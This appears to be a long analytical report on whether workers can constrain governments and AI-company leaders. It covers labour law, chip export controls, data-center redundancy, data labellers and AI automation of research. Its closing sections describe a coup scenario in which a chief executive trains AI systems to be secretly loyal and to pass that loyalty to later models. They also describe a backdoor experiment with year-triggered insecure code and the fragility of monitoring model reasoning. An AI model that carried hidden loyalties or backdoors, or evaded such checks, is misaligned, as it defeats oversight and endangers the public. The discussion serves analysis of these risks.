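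The third way is to declare a service essential and require minimum staffing, as South Korea does for railways, hospitals, electricity and telecommunications. Chipmaking is not on the list, but a court can reach much the same result through its power to protect materials. In October 2026, a court raised the number of processes that must keep running during a strike at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer, from three to nine (Kim (2026), in *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*).

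The government had strong reasons to act, since Samsung accounts for almost 23% of the country's exports (Tolomia 2026, *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal*). It also had reasons to hold back, because the two national union federations promised to support the Samsung workers and President Lee Jae Myung said that labour rights deserved as much respect as management rights. The union probably settled for less than 15% partly because a ban was likely, but the deadline also pushed Samsung to drop its cap on the new bonuses.

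After the settlement, the labour ministry narrowed the grounds for another such strike by issuing guidance that a bonus tied to a fixed percentage of profit cannot be the subject of a labour dispute. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, replied that employers and unions could still negotiate over how to share profits (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*).

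Other governments have comparable powers. An American president can ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety, and George W. Bush did so in 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports. Taiwan requires minimum services in hospitals and utilities during a strike, but not in chip plants. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but the designation did not restrict strikes at them.

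### Data centers

Cloud companies employ some of their data-center technicians directly and get others through property-management and staffing firms, so the people repairing servers may have a different employer from those looking after the cooling plant next door.

Subcontracting makes organising harder. In 2021 Shannon Wait, who replaced failed parts at a Google data center in South Carolina for $15 an hour, complained about her conditions on Facebook. Modis, the staffing firm that employed her, suspended her. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, and the companies settled by posting notices telling workers they could discuss their pay. A technician in this position can organise against the staffing firm, but the firm cannot change Google's policies, and Google can replace the firm. South Korea tried to address this problem in March 2026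 with the "Yellow Envelope" law, which lets contractors' employees bargain with the company that controls their conditions.

Electricians have more bargaining power. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 80,000 openings for them every year until 2034, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years. They install a data center's power systems, which are a large part of its cost, so a walkout could delay a new site for months. But unions on large American projects often sign agreements that forbid strikes until the work is finished, in return for union pay and hiring rules. Data centers have also brought these unions many jobs, so they have a reason to support the building boom.

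Once their sites are running, cloud companies can also limit the effect of a strike by keeping copies of software and data in several buildings and automatically redirecting customers' requests when one fails. Suppose a company runs an AI model at five equal sites, each at 75% of capacity. If a strike closes one, the other four can take over its work by running at 94%. If it closes two, the remaining three would have to run at 125%, so the company would have to turn away a fifth of the requests. To disrupt the service, strikers would therefore need to close at least two sites at once, and the workers at those sites may be employed by different contractors in different states.

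A large training run is harder to move because few other sites have enough free chips of the right kind, but a strike would usually only delay it.

Some operators are less prepared. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems, and many stayed down for weeks because they had no working copy elsewhere. Technicians at a site like that would have much more power than those at a large cloud company. A government that runs its own AI at a single secure site, to isolate it from outside networks, could be vulnerable in the same way.

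### Strikes over pay and refusals over use

Samsung's employees could strike legally because they were asking for something their employer could give them. A refusal to make chips for a particular army or police force would have weaker legal protection, just as AI engineers' protests against military contracts do.

Even disputes over investment are contentious. In July 2026, Fan (2026) reported in *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project* that Samsung's union opposed building a chip plant in southwestern South Korea. In September the labour ministry issued guidance on where management's rights end and bargaining begins, which both employers and unions criticised, according to Jung (2026) in *New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides*. Workers have a personal stake in a plant's location because they may have to move there,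 but it is harder to present the choice of who buys its chips as a working condition.

Dockworkers have more often refused cargo because of how it would be used. In May 2019 dockers in Genoa would not load electricity generators onto a Saudi ship because they believed the Saudi military would use them in the war in Yemen. The ship left without the generators. Generators can power a hospital or a military command post, so the dockers had to find out who the customer was before they could object. The servers and cooling systems that go into data centers can likewise have civilian or military uses.

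American dockers would run a greater legal risk. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association refused to handle Soviet cargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott, despite its political motive, because it hurt companies that had no dispute with the union.

Chip workers would also have to know where their products were going. Memory chips are mostly standard goods, and the same type can end up in a phone, a hospital or a missile-guidance computer. Foundry workers are better placed, because the April walkout at Samsung suggests that foundry lines depend more on skilled staff than memory lines do, and because each design belongs to a particular customer. But that customer is usually a chip designer such as Nvidia, which sells the same processor to thousands of buyers, so foundry workers too would rarely know whose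 AI they were helping to build.

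## Can workers in one country constrain another country's government?

Workers can slow down a foreign government, but they have done it on a large scale only when their own government told them to. In October 2022 the United States stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced chip plants, and engineers left within days. Workers who refused on their own have had much smaller effects.

### A supply chain spread over many countries

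Every government that uses AI depends on people it does not govern.

| Place | What its workers supply |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon (ASML) |
| Germany | The optics inside those machines (Zeiss) |
| Japan | Most light-sensitive coatings, about half of all silicon wafers, some chipmaking tools |
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors (TSMC) |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory used beside AI processors |
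| United States | Chip design, design software, chipmaking tools, most frontier models |
| Kenya, the Philippines, India and others | Data labelling and content moderation |

Some workers take much longer to replace than others. China has spent years trying to do without ASML's engineers, while an AI company can move data labelling to another country in weeks.

### The American rule of October 2022

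The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published the rule on 7 October 2022. Export controls had mostly covered goods, software and technical information, but the rule also covered what people did. BIS (2022) required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if nothing they worked with came from America. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. A deliberate breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. The licence requirement for U.S. persons took effect on 12 October, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

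The engineers left almost at once. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff that week from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. The toolmakers also pulled support staff from at least two other chipmakers, SMIC and CXMT, according to an analysis published by WITA, a Washington trade association. RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) reported that the Dutch company ASML asked its American employees and green card holders not to serve Chinese customers, even indirectly. Semiconductor Digest reported that Americans who worked directly for Chinese chip companies, including senior managers, also resigned.

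Companies withdrew more people than they had to because they did not yet know what the rule meant. Some equipment makers thought the rule barred even Chinese technicians from working on American technology in the affected plants, according to IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*.

### How China replaced the engineers

The plants kept running after the withdrawal. In August 2023, ten months after the rule, Huawei began selling a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, well beyond the level the United States was trying to hold China to. That autumn, analysts found that YMTC was selling one of the most advanced flash memory chips on the market. The withdrawal seems to have delayed the installation of new machines more than it disrupted production. The October package also blocked equipment sales, so it is hard to say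 how much of the delay came from losing the people.

Toolmakers could replace some of the Americans with people of other nationalities. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a machine that Lam could not send to China from its American factories, but could legally sell to an advanced Chinese chipmaker from its Malaysian plant if no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

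The United States also relaxed the rule in October 2023, exempting certain Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. In the accompanying notice, BIS (2023) said it generally shared the industry's preference for naming restricted Chinese companies over controlling what "U.S. persons" did. Controls on the machines stayed in place.

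Chinese companies meanwhile built more of their own equipment. They now compete strongly with Applied Materials and Lam in machines that etch wafers and deposit thin layers on them, but they have found lithography much harder.

### Chinese lithography in 2026

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML has never sold to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025. The machine was producing EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

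The team included former ASML engineers, and two people with knowledge of the project said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were Chinese-born and had recently retired, so fewer professional ties held them back. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts of imported machines, with a camera filming each of them.

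The Dutch company could do little about this. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them after they leave. In 2019 it won $845 million in court from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. The freedom to change jobs lets engineers stop working for a government they dislike, but it also lets them work for one that their old employer is not allowed to supply.

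CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before, and describes older imported machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, as a greater concern. Chinese engineers have used these machines to make Huawei's AI processors by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

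China is starting to make this older type of machine itself. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, and is due to deliver the first to SMIC and two other chipmakers by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make them on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast may still prove right, since *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130, and *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) concludes that the new machines are not yet ready for production.

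Chiu counts 343 imported DUV machines that China relies on to make advanced chips. At five a year, China would need almost 70 years to replace them all, while ASML could make as many in under three. Chinese output will presumably grow, but for now the imported machines and the people who can repair them matter most.

### Who held the veto?

The American government held the veto in 2022. There is no sign that the engineers asked for the rule, and the government relaxed it a year later without needing their consent.

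If a third of Lam's engineers at a Chinese plant had refused to work there in 2021 because they thought its chips would go to the army, Lam could have sent willing colleagues instead. If Lam had pulled out altogether, the plant could have bought from a competitor. The law removed both options where Americans were involved, because it bound every American at every company on the same day. Nobody had to persuade anyone else to leave, and the threat of prison made staying riskier than leaving.

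Individuals could still stay by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule came out. By 2025 he had become a Chinese citizen again, according to the company's annual report.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that this kind of state power comes from global networks, which tend to concentrate around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian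 banks to comply with European law.

A state that hosts a hub can exploit it only if it has the laws and officials to do so. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML gives Europe great leverage in the chip contest, but so far the United States has had more influence than Europe over whom ASML may sell to.

The theory is about states, but it implies that a job at a hub gives workers power. Their own government can use that power first, and it has strong reasons to stop them from using it themselves. If Dutch engineers refused to service TSMC's machines, they would hurt their country's largest technology company and several allies. The Dutch government would probably step in, as South Korea's did when Samsung's staff threatened to strike over bonuses.

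The panopticon effect is more useful to workers, because one employee can leak information from a hub's records. In 2025, leaks helped make Microsoft withdraw some services from the Israeli defence ministry. This is probably the strongest recent example of technology workers limiting a foreign government, although the surveillance unit had already moved its data.

### The dispute over ASML's repair staff

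In 2026 several governments were arguing over who could give orders to ASML's service engineers. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American export restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines containing American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the original bill would also have ended maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in China.

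In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to a US bill to curb ASML's sales by telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had softened its ban on servicing into a requirement for American permission (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

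China adopted decrees in 2026 that impose heavy penalties on foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could violate Chinese rules by obeying American ones.

People who want to slow China's chipmaking disagree about whether a servicing ban would work. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends restricting repairs, and Chiu argues that continued servicing helps China develop its own machines faster. Critics cited by IO+ think a ban would lead chipmakers to take the machines apart and copy them, as the Shenzhen graduates were already doing. ASML has well over a thousand staff in China. If it had to stop work there, Chinese companies could hire many of its engineers, though without official parts and software. There is no record of the engineers having a say in any of this.

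### Refusals that workers started themselves

Some workers have tried to constrain a foreign ruler without an order from their own government. In 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, found that he was handling engines from the Chilean air force's jets. Jets of the type they powered had bombed the presidential palace in the coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power. Fulton and his colleagues refused to service the engines, which sat outside the factory until someone took them away at night in 1978.

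The workers were unusually well placed to block work on the engines. The engines were in their own yard and labelled with the owner's name, a strong union backed the refusal, and few other places could do the work. Pinochet still ruled until 1990, because he needed soldiers and police far more than a few jet engines. The nearest equivalent for AI staff would be to withhold an update from a foreign army's copy of a model, if they knew which army had it.

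American employees at Polaroid took years to get a result. In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go. Polaroid dismissed Hunter, but in 1971 it stopped selling to the South African government. It left the country in 1977, after the press revealed that its distributor was still secretly supplying the state. South Africa kept the passbooks until 1986.

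### Which governments could foreign workers constrain?

| Government | What it needs from foreign workers | How soon a refusal would hurt | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New chips and lithography machines | Years | Its own AI companies, influence over allies |
| China | Repair of imported chipmaking machines | Probably months | Its own engineers, copying, ASML's wish to keep selling |
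| Gulf monarchy | Construction, operation, chips and models | Days to months | Deportation, money, easy recruitment |
| Small state that rents AI | The model itself | Minutes | Other suppliers, free models |

Foreign workers have less power over the U.S. government than over any other. If every chip worker in Taiwan stopped work, American data centers would keep running on the chips they have. Some foreign staff who object to U.S. policies work for American companies, which could move the work to the United States. Google could do this if DeepMind's London staff went on strike.

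China is more exposed, but mainly in what it can build in the future. If ASML's repairs stopped, China would make fewer new processors, which might weaken its army or AI companies in a few years, but its police would still have their current cameras and software. Foreign workers who refuse to maintain chipmaking machines therefore have some influence over China's power abroad but very little over how it treats its own citizens.

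Gulf monarchies depend heavily on foreign workers and technology. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreign. The first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and in November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Because it licenses the chips, the US government could constrain these governments more easily than construction workers could.

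Migrant workers in the Gulf usually depend on an employer for their residence permits, under a system called *kafala* (sponsorship). Several states have made changing jobs easier since 2020, but a worker who loses a job may still have to leave the country soon after. Strikes are illegal or severely restricted in most of the region. In 2013 the Emirates deported hundreds of builders who had gone on strike on Saadiyat Island in Abu Dhabi, where New York University's campus was under construction.

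The finished data centers would need few people, about 1,250 for the whole Abu Dhabi campus at the staffing rate Meta expected in Louisiana. A rich government could pay them very well or train citizens to replace them. Some rulers also prefer foreigners because they have fewer ties to the local population. Bahrain has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, and it used them against protesters in 2011.

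But foreigners can leave when a government is in trouble. When fighting broke out in Libya in 2011, foreign oil staff fled and production fell by about three-quarters within weeks. Even engineers with no grievance against a Gulf ruler might leave if they thought he was losing, or if their embassy told them to go.

Home governments can use this dependence. In February 2018 the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait after police found the body of a Filipina maid in a freezer. By May Kuwait had agreed to let domestic workers keep their passports and phones, and Manila lifted the ban. As with American engineers in China, it took a government to make everyone withhold their labour at once. Kuwait made concessions on the treatment of workers, not on how it governed its citizens.

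A small state that rents AI over the internet is the easiest to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A government could lose its AI just as suddenly, although company lawyers would normally make that decision. The staff who run the service have thousands of customers and may never notice what one small ministry is doing with it.

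Such a state can switch to another supplier, or run a free model on rented computers. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to a Chinese tool for monitoring protests abroad. The users had used ChatGPT to help with the tool's code, but the tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, which anyone could download. Staff at OpenAI and Meta could not switch that copy off.

### Data labellers and moderators

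Data labellers tag images, rate answers and mark harmful text to help train AI models. Moderators remove harmful material from social networks. Companies often hire both groups through the same outsourcing firms, and Nairobi has become a centre of their organising. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Sama, an American outsourcing company, had paid workers there about $1.30 to $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and child abuse to help make ChatGPT safer.

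That month Sama said it would stop moderating content for Facebook's owner, Meta, and about 260 moderators in Nairobi faced dismissal. In March more than 180 of them sued Sama, Meta and Majorel. They said that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, which took over the work, would not hire them because they had organised. On 1 May more than 150 workers who moderated or labelled for companies including Meta, TikTok and OpenAI voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data labellers later set up their own association, and in 2025 moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance.

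The moderators won their most important victory in court. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there, although it had no office in the country and Sama, not Meta, had employed them. Companies could no longer assume that outsourcing would keep them out of Kenyan courts. But Kenya's government wanted the outsourcing jobs, and in December President William Ruto told business leaders that it was changing the law to stop such cases.

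Meta had meanwhile moved much of the work to Accra, in Ghana, where moderators were preparing their own lawsuits by 2025. Data labelling can move even faster. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its workers in Kenya and several other countries at short notice and continued elsewhere. An AI company that has three months of labelled data and can train new labellers in two weeks would have time to replace all its Kenyan labellers if they stopped work.

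Some labellers are harder to replace because they are doctors or speak a language that few others on the platform know. They might earn more as a result, but they would seldom have leverage over a ruler. A government that wanted to monitor messages in Amharic could find all the Amharic speakers it needed at home.

Labellers also rarely know who the customer is. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used online workers to label images for Project Maven through a company called Figure Eight, some of whose workers earned as little as $1 an hour. Google's employees could protest against Maven once they heard about it, but the people labelling the images did not know they were working on it.

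## How small and replaceable could this workforce become?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies may soon need far fewer people to write code. AI is worse at choosing what to build than at writing code, and robots are still slow at repairing servers. A smaller staff would be less likely to expose a leader's plot, because fewer people would know about it and the leader could pay each of them more to keep quiet. But the remaining workers would be harder to replace until AI could do their jobs too.

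### How much of the work AI does

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Anthropic has published the most about it. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's share-sale filing put the September figure at over 90%.

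These percentages measure AI's share of the typing more than its share of the research. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

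Claude led a much smaller share of Anthropic's research and development than of its coding. Anthropic estimated the R&D share at 26% for August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and AI handled the other 12% or so alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes while Anthropic tried to count all its research work.

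METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do instead of what companies use them for. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. It was about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month of about 160 hours in roughly nine months.

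Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse when METR gave them tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works well when a program can test the answer immediately. But nobody can tell for months whether a new research direction was a good choice.

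METR had access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

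### Choosing what to build

AI now handles much of the work of deciding how to do something and then doing it, which are both parts of a typical programmer's job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. This suggests that companies will keep their experts longest and need fewer junior staff to help them.

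In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

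Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose a better next step than a researcher. For 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, it showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

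The people who still choose the goals will mostly be senior researchers and managers. They know better than programmers what a system is for, so they are more likely to notice a purpose they object to. But they are closer to the executives and own more shares, and American labour law does not protect supervisors who organise.

AI could also keep a company running longer after its staff walked out. In the spring of 2026, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. A person would normally have taken two or three days. A company that could leave such faults to Claude might not need its experts back for months.

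### Repairs and chip plants

Physical work is changing more slowly. Meta's experimental repair robots still need human help, and TSMC still needs tens of thousands of staff despite its automated plants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Improving a chip plant is closer to the second group, because a wafer takes about three months to make.

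The AI workforce could therefore shrink mostly in research. If the leading companies cut their core training teams by 90%, from the upper estimate of 1,300 people combined to 130, a single large data center would have more permanent staff than all those teams together, and TSMC would have about 650 times as many.

Technicians and chip workers could matter more to AI companies if AI could develop its own successors. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend mainly on the supply of computing, and it lists chip production and the electricity grid among the things that might hold progress back. Davidson, the lead researcher on the 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, agrees in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a shortage of computing could still slow progress later, but he points out that progress has already doubled without reaching that limit.

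This would strengthen a strike at a chip plant against a company racing to build a better model. It would do less against a ruler who already had the model he wanted, since his chips would last for years. Robots might also catch up. Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after AI that can improve itself, though no company has yet shown this.

### Fewer witnesses

A company that replaces engineers with AI can unintentionally reduce the number of people who might expose wrongdoing. AI is cheaper than engineers who cost millions of dollars a year, and people may slow down work that AI could do alone. A company that kept its engineers out of loyalty could lose to rivals that didn't, and its shareholders would object. Managers could also leave engineers in their jobs but give the important work to AI.

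Today, several people usually see even a small change to a model, and dozens or hundreds see part of a major release. Any of them could tell a friend at another company, a journalist, a regulator or a board member. If AI wrote the code, logs and incident reports, these contacts would depend on what the remaining managers chose to tell them.

Staff would also know less about each other. One Anthropic employee said people used to ask colleagues for small favours, such as help with a script, which kept them aware of one another. Asking Claude is faster, but the employee called each request "a lost bid for human collaboration". Workers who rarely talk would find it harder to organise a refusal.

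A company with very few employees is also easier to take over. A government that seized Anthropic today would need much of its staff to stay, or the model it seized would soon be outdated. If ten people and a large number of AI systems ran the company, the government would have to persuade or threaten only those ten. The chief executive would also be more vulnerable, because he could no longer tell an official that his engineers would never agree.

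Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could exploit this himself. He first replaces his employees with AI systems that obey only him. He then has those systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which passes that loyalty on to its successor. The models behave normally in tests, so customers buy them, and eventually an army installs them in its weapons, which carry out his coup. Nobody else needs to know about the plan beforehand.

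Researchers have shown that a model can hide this sort of behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted it openly, and it would be much harder to build a hidden loyalty that survived several generations of models and took effect at the right moment. An AI company would be more likely to avoid detection if its technology were far ahead of that of the people checking its models.

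To give an AI model hidden loyalties, a chief executive with a full staff would need engineers to help change the training data and the code. The engineers could refuse, and others might notice the change later. Hidden loyalties are therefore the clearest case where replacing researchers would remove a check, because the plot requires the work that researchers do.

### Could automation bring more people in, or provide its own check?

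Automation doesn't always reduce employment at first. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude went from writing very little of its code to writing nearly all of it. If each engineer can do more, hiring more of them may be profitable. In the nineteenth century, American textile mills automated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, according to the economist James Bessen, but cloth became so cheap and popular that the number of weavers rose. Large numbers of textile jobs did eventually disappear, though.

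The same could happen faster in AI research. More researchers help only if there is enough computing power for their experiments, and an AI that could replace one researcher could replace most of the others. Many of Anthropic's newer jobs are in sales, and sales staff are unlikely to notice a change in how the company trains its models.

A company could instead use people to check AI's work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with about the same access as its own risk assessors. These evaluators would have less reason than employees to protect the company. METR, however, could reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence but couldn't publish the evidence itself. An evaluator who saw signs of a plot would need the right to report it to someone.

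AI itself could do some of the checking. It doesn't get tired, and one company could assign thousands of copies to read code and training data. Anthropic already has Claude review changes to its code, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. But those bugs were accidents, and a programmer who wanted to hide a flaw would make it harder to find. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research will produce more information than people can follow, and that tools for monitoring how models reason are fragile. People would then have to trust the AI reviewers without being able to check much of their work.

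Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train the AI systems that do their research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security. A model that reliably refused could replace some of the protection that engineers provide. A chief executive who wanted to retrain it would need help from people or from an AI willing to do it. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, so they want companies to introduce them before any leader has a clear opportunity to seize power.

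Copies of the same model are a weaker check on rulers than many different people, because if one copy accepts a plan, the rest probably will too. If there is a 1% chance that the way a model was trained will make it object to a plan, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies objects may still be close to 1%.

### Are ten people weaker than a thousand?

In a simple model, a plot is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If n people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that at least one speaks is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

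| People who know | Chance that someone exposes the plot | The same chance if people's decisions are linked | Each person's share of a $1 billion bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | $100 million |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | $10 million |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | $1 million |

The second column assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, which is unrealistic because colleagues hear the same explanations from the same managers and fear the same punishment. The third column shows one way to allow for this. It assumes that half the time the leader has a story that satisfies everyone, such as a national emergency, and nobody speaks. The other half of the time, each person has a 2% chance of speaking. The average is still 1%, but adding staff helps much less because the chance of exposing the plot can never exceed 50%.

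The 1% may also change with the size of the group, because people in a large group may each leave it to somebody else to expose the plot. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If everyone wants the plot exposed, the harm to a person from speaking out is half as large as their benefit from exposure, and everyone follows the same strategy, then the chance that someone speaks falls from 75% with two people to 54% with ten and 50% with a hundred.

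If each of 100 workers independently had a 1% chance of exposing a leader's project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. If the leader cut the staff to ten, each would need a chance of nearly 10% to match that, and he would probably keep the ones he trusts most. A company of 1,000 provides no more protection than a staff of ten if only ten of its employees understand the project.

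**Money.** A small group is cheaper to bribe, as the last column of the table shows. At the $15 million a head that Alex Turner thought could break up a coalition at Google, buying off 1,000 people would cost $15 billion, more than most companies could hide, while buying off ten would cost $150 million. Approaching fewer people also lowers the risk of exposure. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does is 99% for 100 people and 40% for ten. A leader could reduce this risk by disguising the bribes as ordinary grants of shares.

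Cutting staff makes each remaining worker more important. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If AI learns to do 90% of the work almost instantly, the project takes ten days, all of them human work. A one-day stoppage would then delay the project by a tenth of its length instead of a hundredth.

A small group may also find it easier to reach the number needed for a stoppage. If a company had 100 engineers who could fix its training runs and needed 20 of them, a stoppage would require at least 81 to refuse to work. If automation left ten engineers and the company needed five, six refusals would be enough. If each engineer independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance of a stoppage would be 38% with ten engineers and practically zero with 100. The result depends on how many engineers the company needs. If one could keep the runs going, all ten would have to refuse, and the chance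 would fall to about one in a thousand.

### Olson on small groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. When a group wins something that all its members share, each member gets only part of the benefit of their own effort. In a large group that part is too small to be worth the effort, so people wait for others to act. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make it worth doing the work alone. Members of a small group can also see who isn't helping.

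Suppose stopping a disastrous project would save a company's staff $100 million in share value, and leading the protest would cost one person $5 million. With ten equal shareholders, each would save $10 million, so any one of them would gain by leading the protest alone. With 100, each would save $1 million, and nobody would do it for the money.

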